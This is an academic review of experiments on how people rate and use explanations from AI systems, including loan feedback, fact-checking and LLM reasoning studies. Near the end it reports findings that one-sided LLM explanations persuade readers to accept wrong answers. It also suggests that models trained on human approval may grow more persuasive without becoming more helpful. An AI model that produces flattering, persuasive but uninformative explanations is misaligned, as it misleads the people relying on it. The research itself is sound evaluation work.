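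Suppose that adding a cause raises an explanation's completeness rating by two points on the six-point scale and leaves the other ratings unchanged. The formula predicts that satisfaction will rise by only 0.34 points, so a researcher would report a large benefit if they asked about completeness but a small one if they asked about satisfaction. However, the weight of completeness depends on which other ratings are in the formula. When Domnich and colleagues left out feasibility and trust, the weight rose from 0.17 to 0.41, and the remaining five ratings still accounted for 58% of the variation in satisfaction.

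The ratings overlap because people seem to form a general impression of an explanation that influences all their answers. Someone who likes an explanation may therefore call it feasible and trustworthy. Satisfaction would then partly cause the ratings that are supposed to predict it. The negative weight for understandability is also less odd than it looks, because the question was about the phrasing and was mainly meant to identify people with poor English.

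The small weight for complexity matters most to the choice between bare and elaborated explanations, and is the easiest to misread. Domnich and colleagues infer that more detail need not reduce satisfaction. But the best score on their complexity scale is 0, the midpoint, and the most satisfied answers cluster around it. A formula that adds a fixed amount for each point cannot represent a peak in the middle, so it could give complexity a small weight even if people cared a great deal about getting the right amount of detail.

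### Choosing between explanations that differ in several ways

Market researchers have a method that makes it less obvious what a study is about. In a conjoint study, people choose between products that differ in several features at once, and a statistical model works out how much each feature contributed to their choices. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, treated explanations as the products. Theirs differed in three ways:

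- They mentioned three features of the person or six.
- They were specific (the name of a website) or general (the type of website).
- They were counterfactuals or rankings of the features that mattered most.

In the first study, 216 people chose between explanations of targeted advertisements and of refused loans. In the second, 960 people judged explanations of loan decisions only, in four groups divided by whether the loan was small or large and whether the bank had granted or refused it.

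The model gives each level of a feature a score, and the scores for three and six features add up to zero. If two explanations are otherwise equal, the probability of choosing the one with six features is

P(six) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2*s*)),

where *s* is the score for six features. The score was 0.324 for advertisements and 0.461 for refused loans, which means that an average respondent would choose six features about 66% of the time in the first case and 72% in the second. In the second study, people significantly preferred six features in every group except the one with small, refused loans.

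Participants preferred more reasons even though every pair also differed in format and specificity, which gave them other things to consider. This is good evidence that the preference does not depend on pairs that differ only in the added reason. For advertisements, format mattered more than the number of features. The gap between the most popular type of ranking and the counterfactual was 1.20, compared with 0.65 between six features and three.

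However, the single score for six features combines rankings and counterfactuals. A six-feature ranking gives six reasons for a decision already made, while a six-feature counterfactual lists six things that would have to be different, which a refused applicant may see as six things to fix. Someone could easily want more features in a ranking but fewer in a counterfactual. Six features also take more words than three, so the method does not separate the effect of the number of causes from the effect of length.

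Respondents chose on behalf of someone else, as in Aryal and Keane's study. One question asked which explanation they would prefer if they were Vero, a fictional woman who had seen an advertisement. Ramon and colleagues point out that people tend to assume others share their tastes, so the answers should partly reflect what the respondents would like. But people might recommend a thorough explanation for Vero that they would skim if it were addressed to them.

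### Letting people answer freely or build their own

Participants who must choose between two explanations cannot say that they want neither. Riveiro and Thill (2022) gave people several scenarios in which a system sorts texts into categories, and asked what explanation they would like, in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*. One group chose from a list and the other answered in their own words. When the system did what people expected, most wanted no explanation. Those who wanted one mostly asked which parts of the text had led to the result.

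When the system did something unexpected, people who chose from a list agreed less about what they wanted, while free answers slightly favoured an account of how the system works internally. Riveiro and Thill suggest that such differences in method may explain some of the disagreement between studies. Their results also raise the question of whether customers who get the loan they expected, as in the accepted loans in Aryal and Keane's study, would want either piece of feedback. If they wouldn't, a preference for the fuller one would matter little in practice.

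Researchers can go further and have people put an explanation together. Scheffers, Bex and Brinkhuis (2026), in *Empirically Testing Explanation Preferences in Computational Argumentation*, did this with 301 people. In one of their scenarios, Jessie saw Stephen at a crime scene, so Stephen is guilty. His father testifies that he was at dinner, and Stephen testifies that he has never been there. Participants explained the conclusion by ticking one or more of four statements:

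- The father is forgetful, which answers his testimony.
- An old photograph shows Stephen at the scene, which answers Stephen's.
- Neither man is a reliable witness, which answers both.
- Someone used Jessie's credit card near the scene, which answers neither.

An explanation is sufficient if it answers every counterargument and contains nothing irrelevant. A sufficient explanation is compact if removing any one statement would make it insufficient, and minimal if no sufficient explanation has fewer statements. The unreliability of both witnesses is therefore a minimal explanation. The father's memory and the photograph together form a compact explanation, but not a minimal one.

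Each person explained eight scenarios, four with two counterarguments and four with three. The table compares their explanations with random choices of the same lengths.

| Type of explanation | Two counterarguments: chosen | By chance | Three counterarguments: chosen | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 51% | 32% | 18% | 8% |
| Compact | 33% | 20% | 9% | 4% |
| Minimal | 23% | 16% | 4% | 3% |

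People chose all three types more often than chance would predict, but partly because they avoided irrelevant statements. In the scenarios with two counterarguments, 658 explanations consisted of a single relevant statement. These showed a modest preference for efficiency, as 273 (41%) used the statement that answered both counterarguments, compared with the 33% expected from random picks among the three relevant statements.

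More strikingly, the explanations were often too short. With two counterarguments, 62% of them consisted of one statement. With three, 53% did, even though no single statement was enough. About two-thirds of the explanations in these harder scenarios contained only relevant statements but left at least one counterargument unanswered.

The short explanations that participants built are weak evidence of how short people want the explanations they receive to be. Someone who builds an explanation has to consider each statement and decide whether to add it, work that someone judging a finished explanation doesn't have to do. Nearly a third of the participants chose exactly one statement every time, the least the software would accept. Scheffers and colleagues suggest that people might favour longer explanations if they evaluated arguments instead of generating them.

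*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) offers some support for this suggestion. One group wrote explanations of what self-driving cars had done, and another rated them. Raters tended to give short explanations lower ratings, whatever question the writers had answered, though they may have been reacting to carelessness rather than length. The question also mattered, as explanations that described a mechanism or a purpose got slightly higher ratings than those written in answer to a counterfactual question.

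The difference between building an explanation and judging one also weakens the argument that AI systems should give few causes because people do so when they explain things to one another. Speakers decide what to mention partly by how much effort it takes and partly by what their listeners want.

### Position, order and the choice of scenarios

Being shown first or second on the page can give an explanation an advantage regardless of its content. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the fuller version and that being shown first adds five percentage points to either version's share. A study that always shows the fuller version first will report 65%. A study that shows it first half the time will get 65% in that half and 55% in the other, which averages to the correct 60%.

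Aryal and Keane varied the order of the explanations from one scenario to the next, and Ramon and colleagues randomised it. Winikoff always showed the full version first. This fixed order cannot explain why preferences went in both directions, but it could have shifted all six results the same way. If being shown first made an explanation more appealing, participants might really have preferred the short version in the two cases without a clear preference.

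Even when the position of the two versions varies, someone who reads about Mark's credit score first will know about it when they read the bare version, which may then seem adequate. When participants rate the versions one after the other, researchers can check for this effect by analysing only each person's first rating, which amounts to a separate evaluation.

Winikoff's participants all saw the scenarios in the same order, so the tasks in which the short version won were also the earliest. The change in later tasks may have come from the content of the explanations, as the missing reasons suggest, or people may have judged differently as they went on. Domnich and colleagues avoided this problem by presenting their scenarios in random order, as did Scheffers and colleagues.

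A small set of scenarios limits what even a large sample can show. Winikoff would have concluded that people prefer short explanations if he had tested only his first two actions, and the opposite if he had tested only the next two. If each version would win in half of all possible scenarios, two scenarios picked at random would agree half the time and suggest a general preference that does not exist. Rachmut and colleagues used a single meeting schedule. Ramon and colleagues had 960 people in their second study, but each group saw the same six questions.

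Some scenarios may also fail to test the intended difference. In at least one of the six scenes Trapp and colleagues used, the occupants could not change any of the relevant conditions, and the causal and counterfactual explanations had the same content in different words. The full explanations Winikoff tested had at most seven reasons. In his computer simulations, the short version saved most when the full one had more than ten, so he did not test the cases in which brevity might help most.

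### Measures to combine

No single measure can show whether people want a reason, how much they want it and whether they would miss it. A study of Mark's loan could combine several, in an order that keeps the earlier answers free of what participants learn later:

1. **An open question.** Before participants see any explanation, they say what Mark would want to know, if anything. This shows whether people want a reason without being offered one.
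2. **A prediction without an explanation.** Participants guess how the bank will decide on another application and say how confident they are.
3. **A separate rating.** Each person reads one version, rates their satisfaction with it, and says whether it has too little detail, too much or about the right amount. The researchers report all three shares as well as the average.
4. **A second prediction.** Participants guess again with the explanation in front of them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used a similar procedure, in which people predicted a model's answer to a follow-up question first without its explanation and then with it.
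5. **A side-by-side comparison.** Using new loan decisions, participants compare the two versions on a five-point scale and can also say that they want neither. The researchers randomise which version comes first.
6. **Different wordings.** One randomly chosen group says which version is more useful, another which is easier to understand, and a third which they would rather receive.

The study would need several dozen loan decisions in random order. If participants chose the credit-score version when they saw both side by side, but were just as satisfied with the bare one when they saw it alone, the bank could expect few customers to mind not getting a reason. If participants had also asked for a reason in the open question, the bank would find it harder to justify leaving it out.

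## Does the preferred explanation help people understand and decide?

XAI researchers often treat satisfaction, trust or preference as evidence that an explanation is good. Others, including Buçinca and colleagues, think these ratings can favour an explanation that helps people less.

There is a good case for relying on preference. People tend to ignore explanations they dislike, and an explanation can't help people who ignore it. Even Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people will pay attention to a system. Readers are also good judges of whether an explanation has answered their question. If Mark only wants to feel that the bank has treated him properly, the goal is to satisfy him.

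People may prefer explanations that do not help them understand or decide. They avoid mental effort where they can, even in serious work such as medical diagnosis, so they may like an explanation because it spares them the checking that would have exposed an error. They may also like a false explanation. In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, which Buçinca and colleagues describe, people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore separates plausibility (whether an explanation seems coherent and understandable), utility (whether it helps people reach a goal) and faithfulness (whether it reflects what the model did). People's preference for an explanation is mostly evidence of its plausibility.

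### Experiments from before 2025

In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI recommended an answer, which was wrong for a quarter of the plates. People also saw a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised for half the plates, and photographs of four plates it had classed as similar for the other half.

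People preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the photographs. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and people could spot the mistake by comparing the pictures. Comparing pictures probably takes more effort than reading a list, which may be why people liked the photographs less but caught more errors with them.

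The preference also depended on the task. In a separate experiment, 183 people only had to predict what the AI would decide, and they preferred the photographs. These results show that people can prefer one format but perform better with another. They don't show whether elaborated explanations are more useful than bare ones, because neither format was a longer version of the other.

Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, tested the effect of adding a cause by putting 64 students in a driving simulator that braked automatically when something blocked the road. Before it braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing. Drivers who heard only that the car was braking ran over the edge of the road 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who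 also heard why. But drivers who heard the full message reported the most negative feelings, such as anxiety and annoyance.

A designer who relied on those feelings would have rejected the message that went with the safest driving. But the evidence is weak, because each group had 16 people and only one of six safety measures, road-edge excursions, showed a significant effect. The printed figures for feelings also conflict with the text. A higher score is supposed to mean better feelings, but the group described as unhappiest has the higher score.

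*Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022) comes closest to testing the kind of reason that Aryal and Keane added to their loan feedback. Its 127 participants learned to predict whether an app would judge a drinker to be over the legal limit for driving. They made 40 predictions with feedback after each, then 40 without. With the feedback, one group read a plain description ("John is over the limit"), another a cause ("John is over the limit because he drank 4 units"), and a third a counterfactual (that 3 units instead of 4 would have kept John under the limit).

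| Feedback | Correct predictions | Satisfaction (8 to 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 59.0% | 25.86 |
| Cause | 61.4% | 22.79 |
| Counterfactual | 63.6% | 27.83 |

The cause repeats a figure that participants could already see, as "because your Amount is $2063" did in the loan study. Participants' predictions were not significantly better with the cause than without it, and their satisfaction was lower, though not significantly. People who choose such a reason when comparing both versions side by side may therefore learn little from it and be no more satisfied when they see it alone.

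The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the description group, by about two cases in 40. It was much more satisfied than the group that read causes, but only about one case in 40 more accurate, a difference that was not significant. The counterfactual group was thus both the most satisfied and the most accurate, but its lead over the cause group was much larger in satisfaction than in accuracy.

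### Help and persuasion

An explanation can change decisions without improving them. To separate these effects, researchers need to know how often people accept the AI's right answers (*h*) and how often they accept its wrong ones (*f*). The difference,

gap = *h* − *f*,

measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones. An explanation that only persuades raises *h* and *f* equally, so the gap stays the same. One that helps people judge the answers widens it.

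Overall accuracy can hide this difference. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the share of its answers that people judge correctly is

*a* × *h* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *f*).

Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to accept an AI's answer, whether it is right or wrong. If the AI is right half the time, the gains and losses cancel out. If it is right 90% of the time, correct judgements rise by 8 points (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10). Persuasive explanations can improve decisions when the AI is nearly always right. But a bank could get the same benefit by telling its staff to follow the system more often, and the explanations would make staff less likely to catch the 10% of answers that are wrong.

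Trust ratings, such as those in the studies by Winikoff and by Truss and colleagues, cannot show whether an explanation widened the gap.

### More confidence and more changed minds

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. They gave 27 students visual puzzles that asked for the missing panel of a pattern. The students first answered alone. They could then change their answer after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation. The explanation was either text written by the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a heatmap made from a different model.

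| Stage | Correct answers | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer improved people's accuracy but not their confidence. Seeing the explanation led to a small but significant rise in confidence, with no improvement in accuracy. The experiment had 27 participants, so it could have missed a modest gain in accuracy, although the results show no sign of one. Steyvers and colleagues had similarly found that longer answers made people more confident but no better at recognising which answers were correct.

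Explanations can also change what people decide. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 283 people predicted whether university students would drop out. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the students. Some participants got no explanation, while others saw which features had mattered most, shown in a bar chart, in written text or by highlighting in the data table.

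When the AI disagreed with someone's first choice, a text explanation multiplied the odds of switching to the AI's answer by about 6.5, compared with no explanation. Someone with a 40% chance of switching without an explanation would have about an 81% chance with one, so the chance would roughly double rather than rise 6.5 times. The estimate is very uncertain (the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 22), and the researchers collected the text data in a later round than the no-explanation data, with a different AI.

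Among people with no experience of AI, those who read text switched 76.7% of the time when the AI was right and 73.3% of the time when it was wrong, a gap of 3.4 points. Among people with experience, the figures were 51.1% and 36.9%, a gap of 14.2 points. The researchers did not test these gaps statistically, but they found that text had significantly less effect on switching among people with experience.

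The format seems to have mattered more than the information. Charts and text had a significant effect on switching and highlighting did not, though all three conveyed which features were important. Many people also read carelessly. In one explanation, Spillner and colleagues hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of participants failed to follow it. In that case the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so they had little reason to read closely.

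### The most helpful explanation, according to readers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) compared readers' ratings with their ability to judge answers. The participants were high-school graduates who knew some science and mathematics but would struggle with problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Each person saw an AI's answers to eight such problems, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for every answer they judged correctly.

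The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. One group saw only the language model DeepSeek R1's answers. Each of the others also saw either the model's full written reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, a separate explanation arguing that the answer was right, or a separate explanation giving arguments for and against it. The table shows how often people said the explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, and how often they accepted right and wrong answers.

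| Shown with the answer | Called helpful | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Arguments for | 83.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 72.4% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |
| Summary of reasoning | 64.0% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Full reasoning | 56.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |

People called the one-sided arguments helpful more often than any other explanation, but those who read them accepted more wrong answers than any other group. The full reasoning got the lowest rating but had the widest gap, slightly wider than that for the arguments for and against. The question people answered may partly explain this mismatch, because an explanation can make an answer easier to follow without making it easier to judge.

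Palod and colleagues call one-sided explanations persuasive but not informative, a stronger claim than their figures support. Compared with no explanation, one-sided arguments raised the acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. False trust, which they measured as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 47.3% with no explanation, 43.9% with one-sided arguments and 40.9% with arguments on both sides.

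The differences between the explanations are also uncertain. The largest difference in how often people accepted wrong answers, 58.0% versus 46.9%, is based on about 100 judgements in each group. Even if every judgement were independent, a difference that large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. The ranking of explanations by gap could easily change in a larger study.

Ratings might become less reliable as companies use them to improve explanations. Palod and colleagues suggest that language models write convincing one-sided explanations partly because developers train them to produce responses that people like. A model trained this way could become more persuasive without helping people detect its errors.

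### Explanations that people welcomed but that changed little

Professionals can like explanations without acting on them. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a prototype that suggested changes to a hospital's shift plan. Sixteen nurses and ward managers each saw six suggestions with short reasons, such as "reduction of overstaffing", and six without.

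Participants generally spoke well of the reasons, but their questionnaire answers did not differ significantly with and without them. They accepted an average of 4.50 suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence was almost the same (5.75 and 5.69 out of 7).

Eye tracking showed that reasons did change where participants looked. The median share of viewing time spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share spent on the schedule fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reduced the need to check the schedule by eye. Less checking would save time if the advice were good but could let errors through if it were bad. It is unclear which happened, because they counted how many suggestions people accepted but didn't score whether accepting them was right.

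*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested 208 participants on eight claims that the researchers knew to be true or false, such as that a windmill never generates as much energy as went into building it. An AI judged each claim true or false, and was wrong half the time. Participants decided whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research, and could open the two documents the verdict was based on.

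One group read explanations of the verdict. Another read explanations of the AI's uncertainty, which pointed out where the evidence agreed or conflicted with the claim. For each claim, the researchers edited both kinds of explanation to the same length. A third group read only a restatement of the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| Explanation | Helpfulness (1 to 5) | Right verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Gap (points) |
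|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement only | 3.32 | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 |
| Of the verdict | 3.88 | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 |
| Of the uncertainty | 3.80 | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 |

People found both fuller explanations significantly more helpful than the restatement, but the groups did not differ significantly in how they used the AI's verdicts. People given only restatements may have made up for the missing explanations by reading the documents, since 83% of them opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups. The fuller explanations therefore seem to have saved people some reading without making their decisions worse, a benefit that measuring only decisions would miss.

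That benefit may depend on having the documents available, and a bank customer who receives a reason in a letter usually has nothing to check it against. Participants relied on the documents when an explanation seemed inadequate or flawed, and some said reading the explanation helped them spot errors in the AI's logic.

### Content that improved decisions

Another experiment by Cohen and colleagues is the clearest case of people making better decisions with the explanation they liked best. They gave 80 students ten logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, along with an AI's answers, six right and four wrong. One group saw only the answers, and the others also saw an explanation by the language model ChatGPT-5, an explanation by a human expert, or the probability that the model gave each option.

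| Shown with the answer | Correct overall | Agreed when AI was right | Found the right answer when AI was wrong | Clarity (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% | – |
| Probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% | 3.74 |
| Expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% | 3.70 |
| Model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% | 4.40 |

The model's explanations did best on every measure, including the ratings for understanding and trust. Students who read them were the only group to beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. Persuasion doesn't easily explain this result, because the explanations helped students both accept the AI's right answers and correct its wrong ones. Even so, students left more than half of the AI's errors uncorrected.

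Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit logic questions because both are in words. A reader can compare each step of the argument with the question and may notice one that does not follow. To check a written explanation of a visual puzzle, the reader must first translate it into shapes and positions. In their larger experiment with visual puzzles, people who read the model's text corrected only 16.2% of its errors, compared with 37.5% for those who saw probabilities, though the differences between the groups were not quite significant (*p* = 0.055). The experiments also used different models, so the kind of task may not fully explain why their results differed.

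Whether people can check an explanation does not depend on its length. The full reasoning in the study by Palod and colleagues gave readers many steps to examine, and the photographs of food used hardly any words but gave them something to compare. But "because he drank 4 units" gave people no way to tell whether four units should put John over the limit.

Arguments against an answer can also help, because readers can see where it might be wrong. In the study by Palod and colleagues, only the group that read arguments for and against accepted clearly fewer wrong answers than the group that saw no explanation, while also accepting more right ones. The benefit was largest for people who thought they might solve the problem given more time. Their judgements were right 64.0% of the time with arguments on both sides and 47.4% of the time with no explanation. People who said they already knew the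 answer did worse with the arguments (61.5%) than without them (80.0%), but there were few such cases.

The fact-checking results suggest that objections must also be clear. The explanations of uncertainty included evidence on both sides, and people who read them used the fewest wrong verdicts, but also the fewest right ones. Some found the explanations contradictory and confusing. One explanation about windmills quoted the same headline as evidence both for and against the claim.

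Telling readers what they cannot conclude from an explanation may help them most. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed 316 people explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. About half saw a chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered an applicant's score. The others saw curves of how the score would change if one feature changed. People often read too much into such explanations. For example, if a chart shows that a feature lowered the score, they may conclude that increasing the feature would raise the score, which the chart does not establish.

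Within each half, one group saw only the explanation. A second group could also question a chatbot, which told them when the explanation could not answer their question, and why. A third group's chatbot did the same and then gave them another explanation that could. Afterwards, everyone answered ten questions about two new applicants without the chatbot. For six of the questions, the correct answer was that the explanation did not contain the information.

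| Support beforehand | Correct answers with the chart | Correct answers with the curves |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 49.3% | 40.1% |
| Limits stated | 61.5% | 49.2% |
| Limits stated and another explanation given | 76.0% | 72.0% |

With the chart, the chatbot groups' scores on the four questions that the explanation did answer rose from 67.6% to about 80%. Those scores would have fallen if the groups had just learned to answer "cannot tell" more often. But the chatbot groups spent five or six minutes longer on the study, so extra practice may account for part of the improvement.

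Understanding had improved greatly, but ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand did not differ significantly. People who had learned about the chart's limits also rated it less detailed than people who had seen only the explanation, probably because they had become more aware of what was missing. Stating an explanation's limits could therefore improve understanding while lowering the score on the explanation satisfaction scale, where explanations that seem detailed and complete score higher.

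However, people rated the chatbot that gave a second explanation as more useful than the one that only stated limits, and these ratings matched the test results. Preference may be a better guide when people have used a tool to answer their own questions than when they judge a finished explanation.

More explanations alone were not enough to correct misunderstandings. Before the main study, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had misread one explanation and then gave them two others that contained the missing information. Several used the new explanations to support their original mistake. They needed to learn not only the right answer but also that their first conclusion did not follow.

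These results can help in choosing what to add to a bare explanation. A bank employee reviewing a model's recommendation to approve a loan might read that the applicant has a fair credit score. Adding a second favourable cause, such as a steady income, would make the recommendation more convincing whether or not it was right. The employee would be more likely to catch an error if the explanation also included the fact that the applicant had missed two recent payments, or that the model had no information about debts to other banks.

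### An experiment on preference as a substitute for usefulness

Most of these experiments compare only two to five kinds of explanation, which is too few to show how well preference predicts usefulness. With two versions, the preferred one would be the more useful half the time by chance. A decisive experiment would need many versions of the same explanations, with preference and usefulness measured independently for each version.

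Researchers could use several dozen past loans with known outcomes and a model that makes enough wrong recommendations to test people. They could write 30 versions of the explanations, varying the length, the number of causes, the points against the recommendation and the facts a reader could check. Some versions should contain only padding or one-sided arguments, because preference is most likely to mislead in those cases.

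One group of participants would compare pairs of versions and say which they preferred, without learning whether the recommendations were right. Each person in a second group would see one version and decide whether to accept the model's recommendations. The researchers would then calculate the gap for each version and correlate it with preference across all 30 versions. Using separate groups prevents participants from trusting a version more because they have just chosen it.

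To be statistically significant, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.36 with 30 versions, or about 0.58 with 12. To measure each gap with a standard error of two points, the researchers would also need about 2,400 judgements per version, half of them on wrong recommendations. If each person judged 20 loans, that would take 120 people per version and 3,600 for all 30 versions, or more if each person's judgements were strongly correlated.

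A statistically significant correlation could still be too weak to be useful, so the researchers should also test how well preference predicts new results. They could write new pairs of explanations, use preference to predict which explanation in each pair would produce the wider gap, and count how often they were right. If they were right nine times in ten, designers could rely on preference for decisions of this kind, but if they did little better than chance, designers would have to measure decisions directly.

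Finally, the researchers should have a language model write hundreds of explanations, select the ones people like best, and measure the gap again. Preference might predict usefulness among ordinary explanations but not among those selected because people like them. Companies that choose explanations by their ratings would need to know whether this happens.
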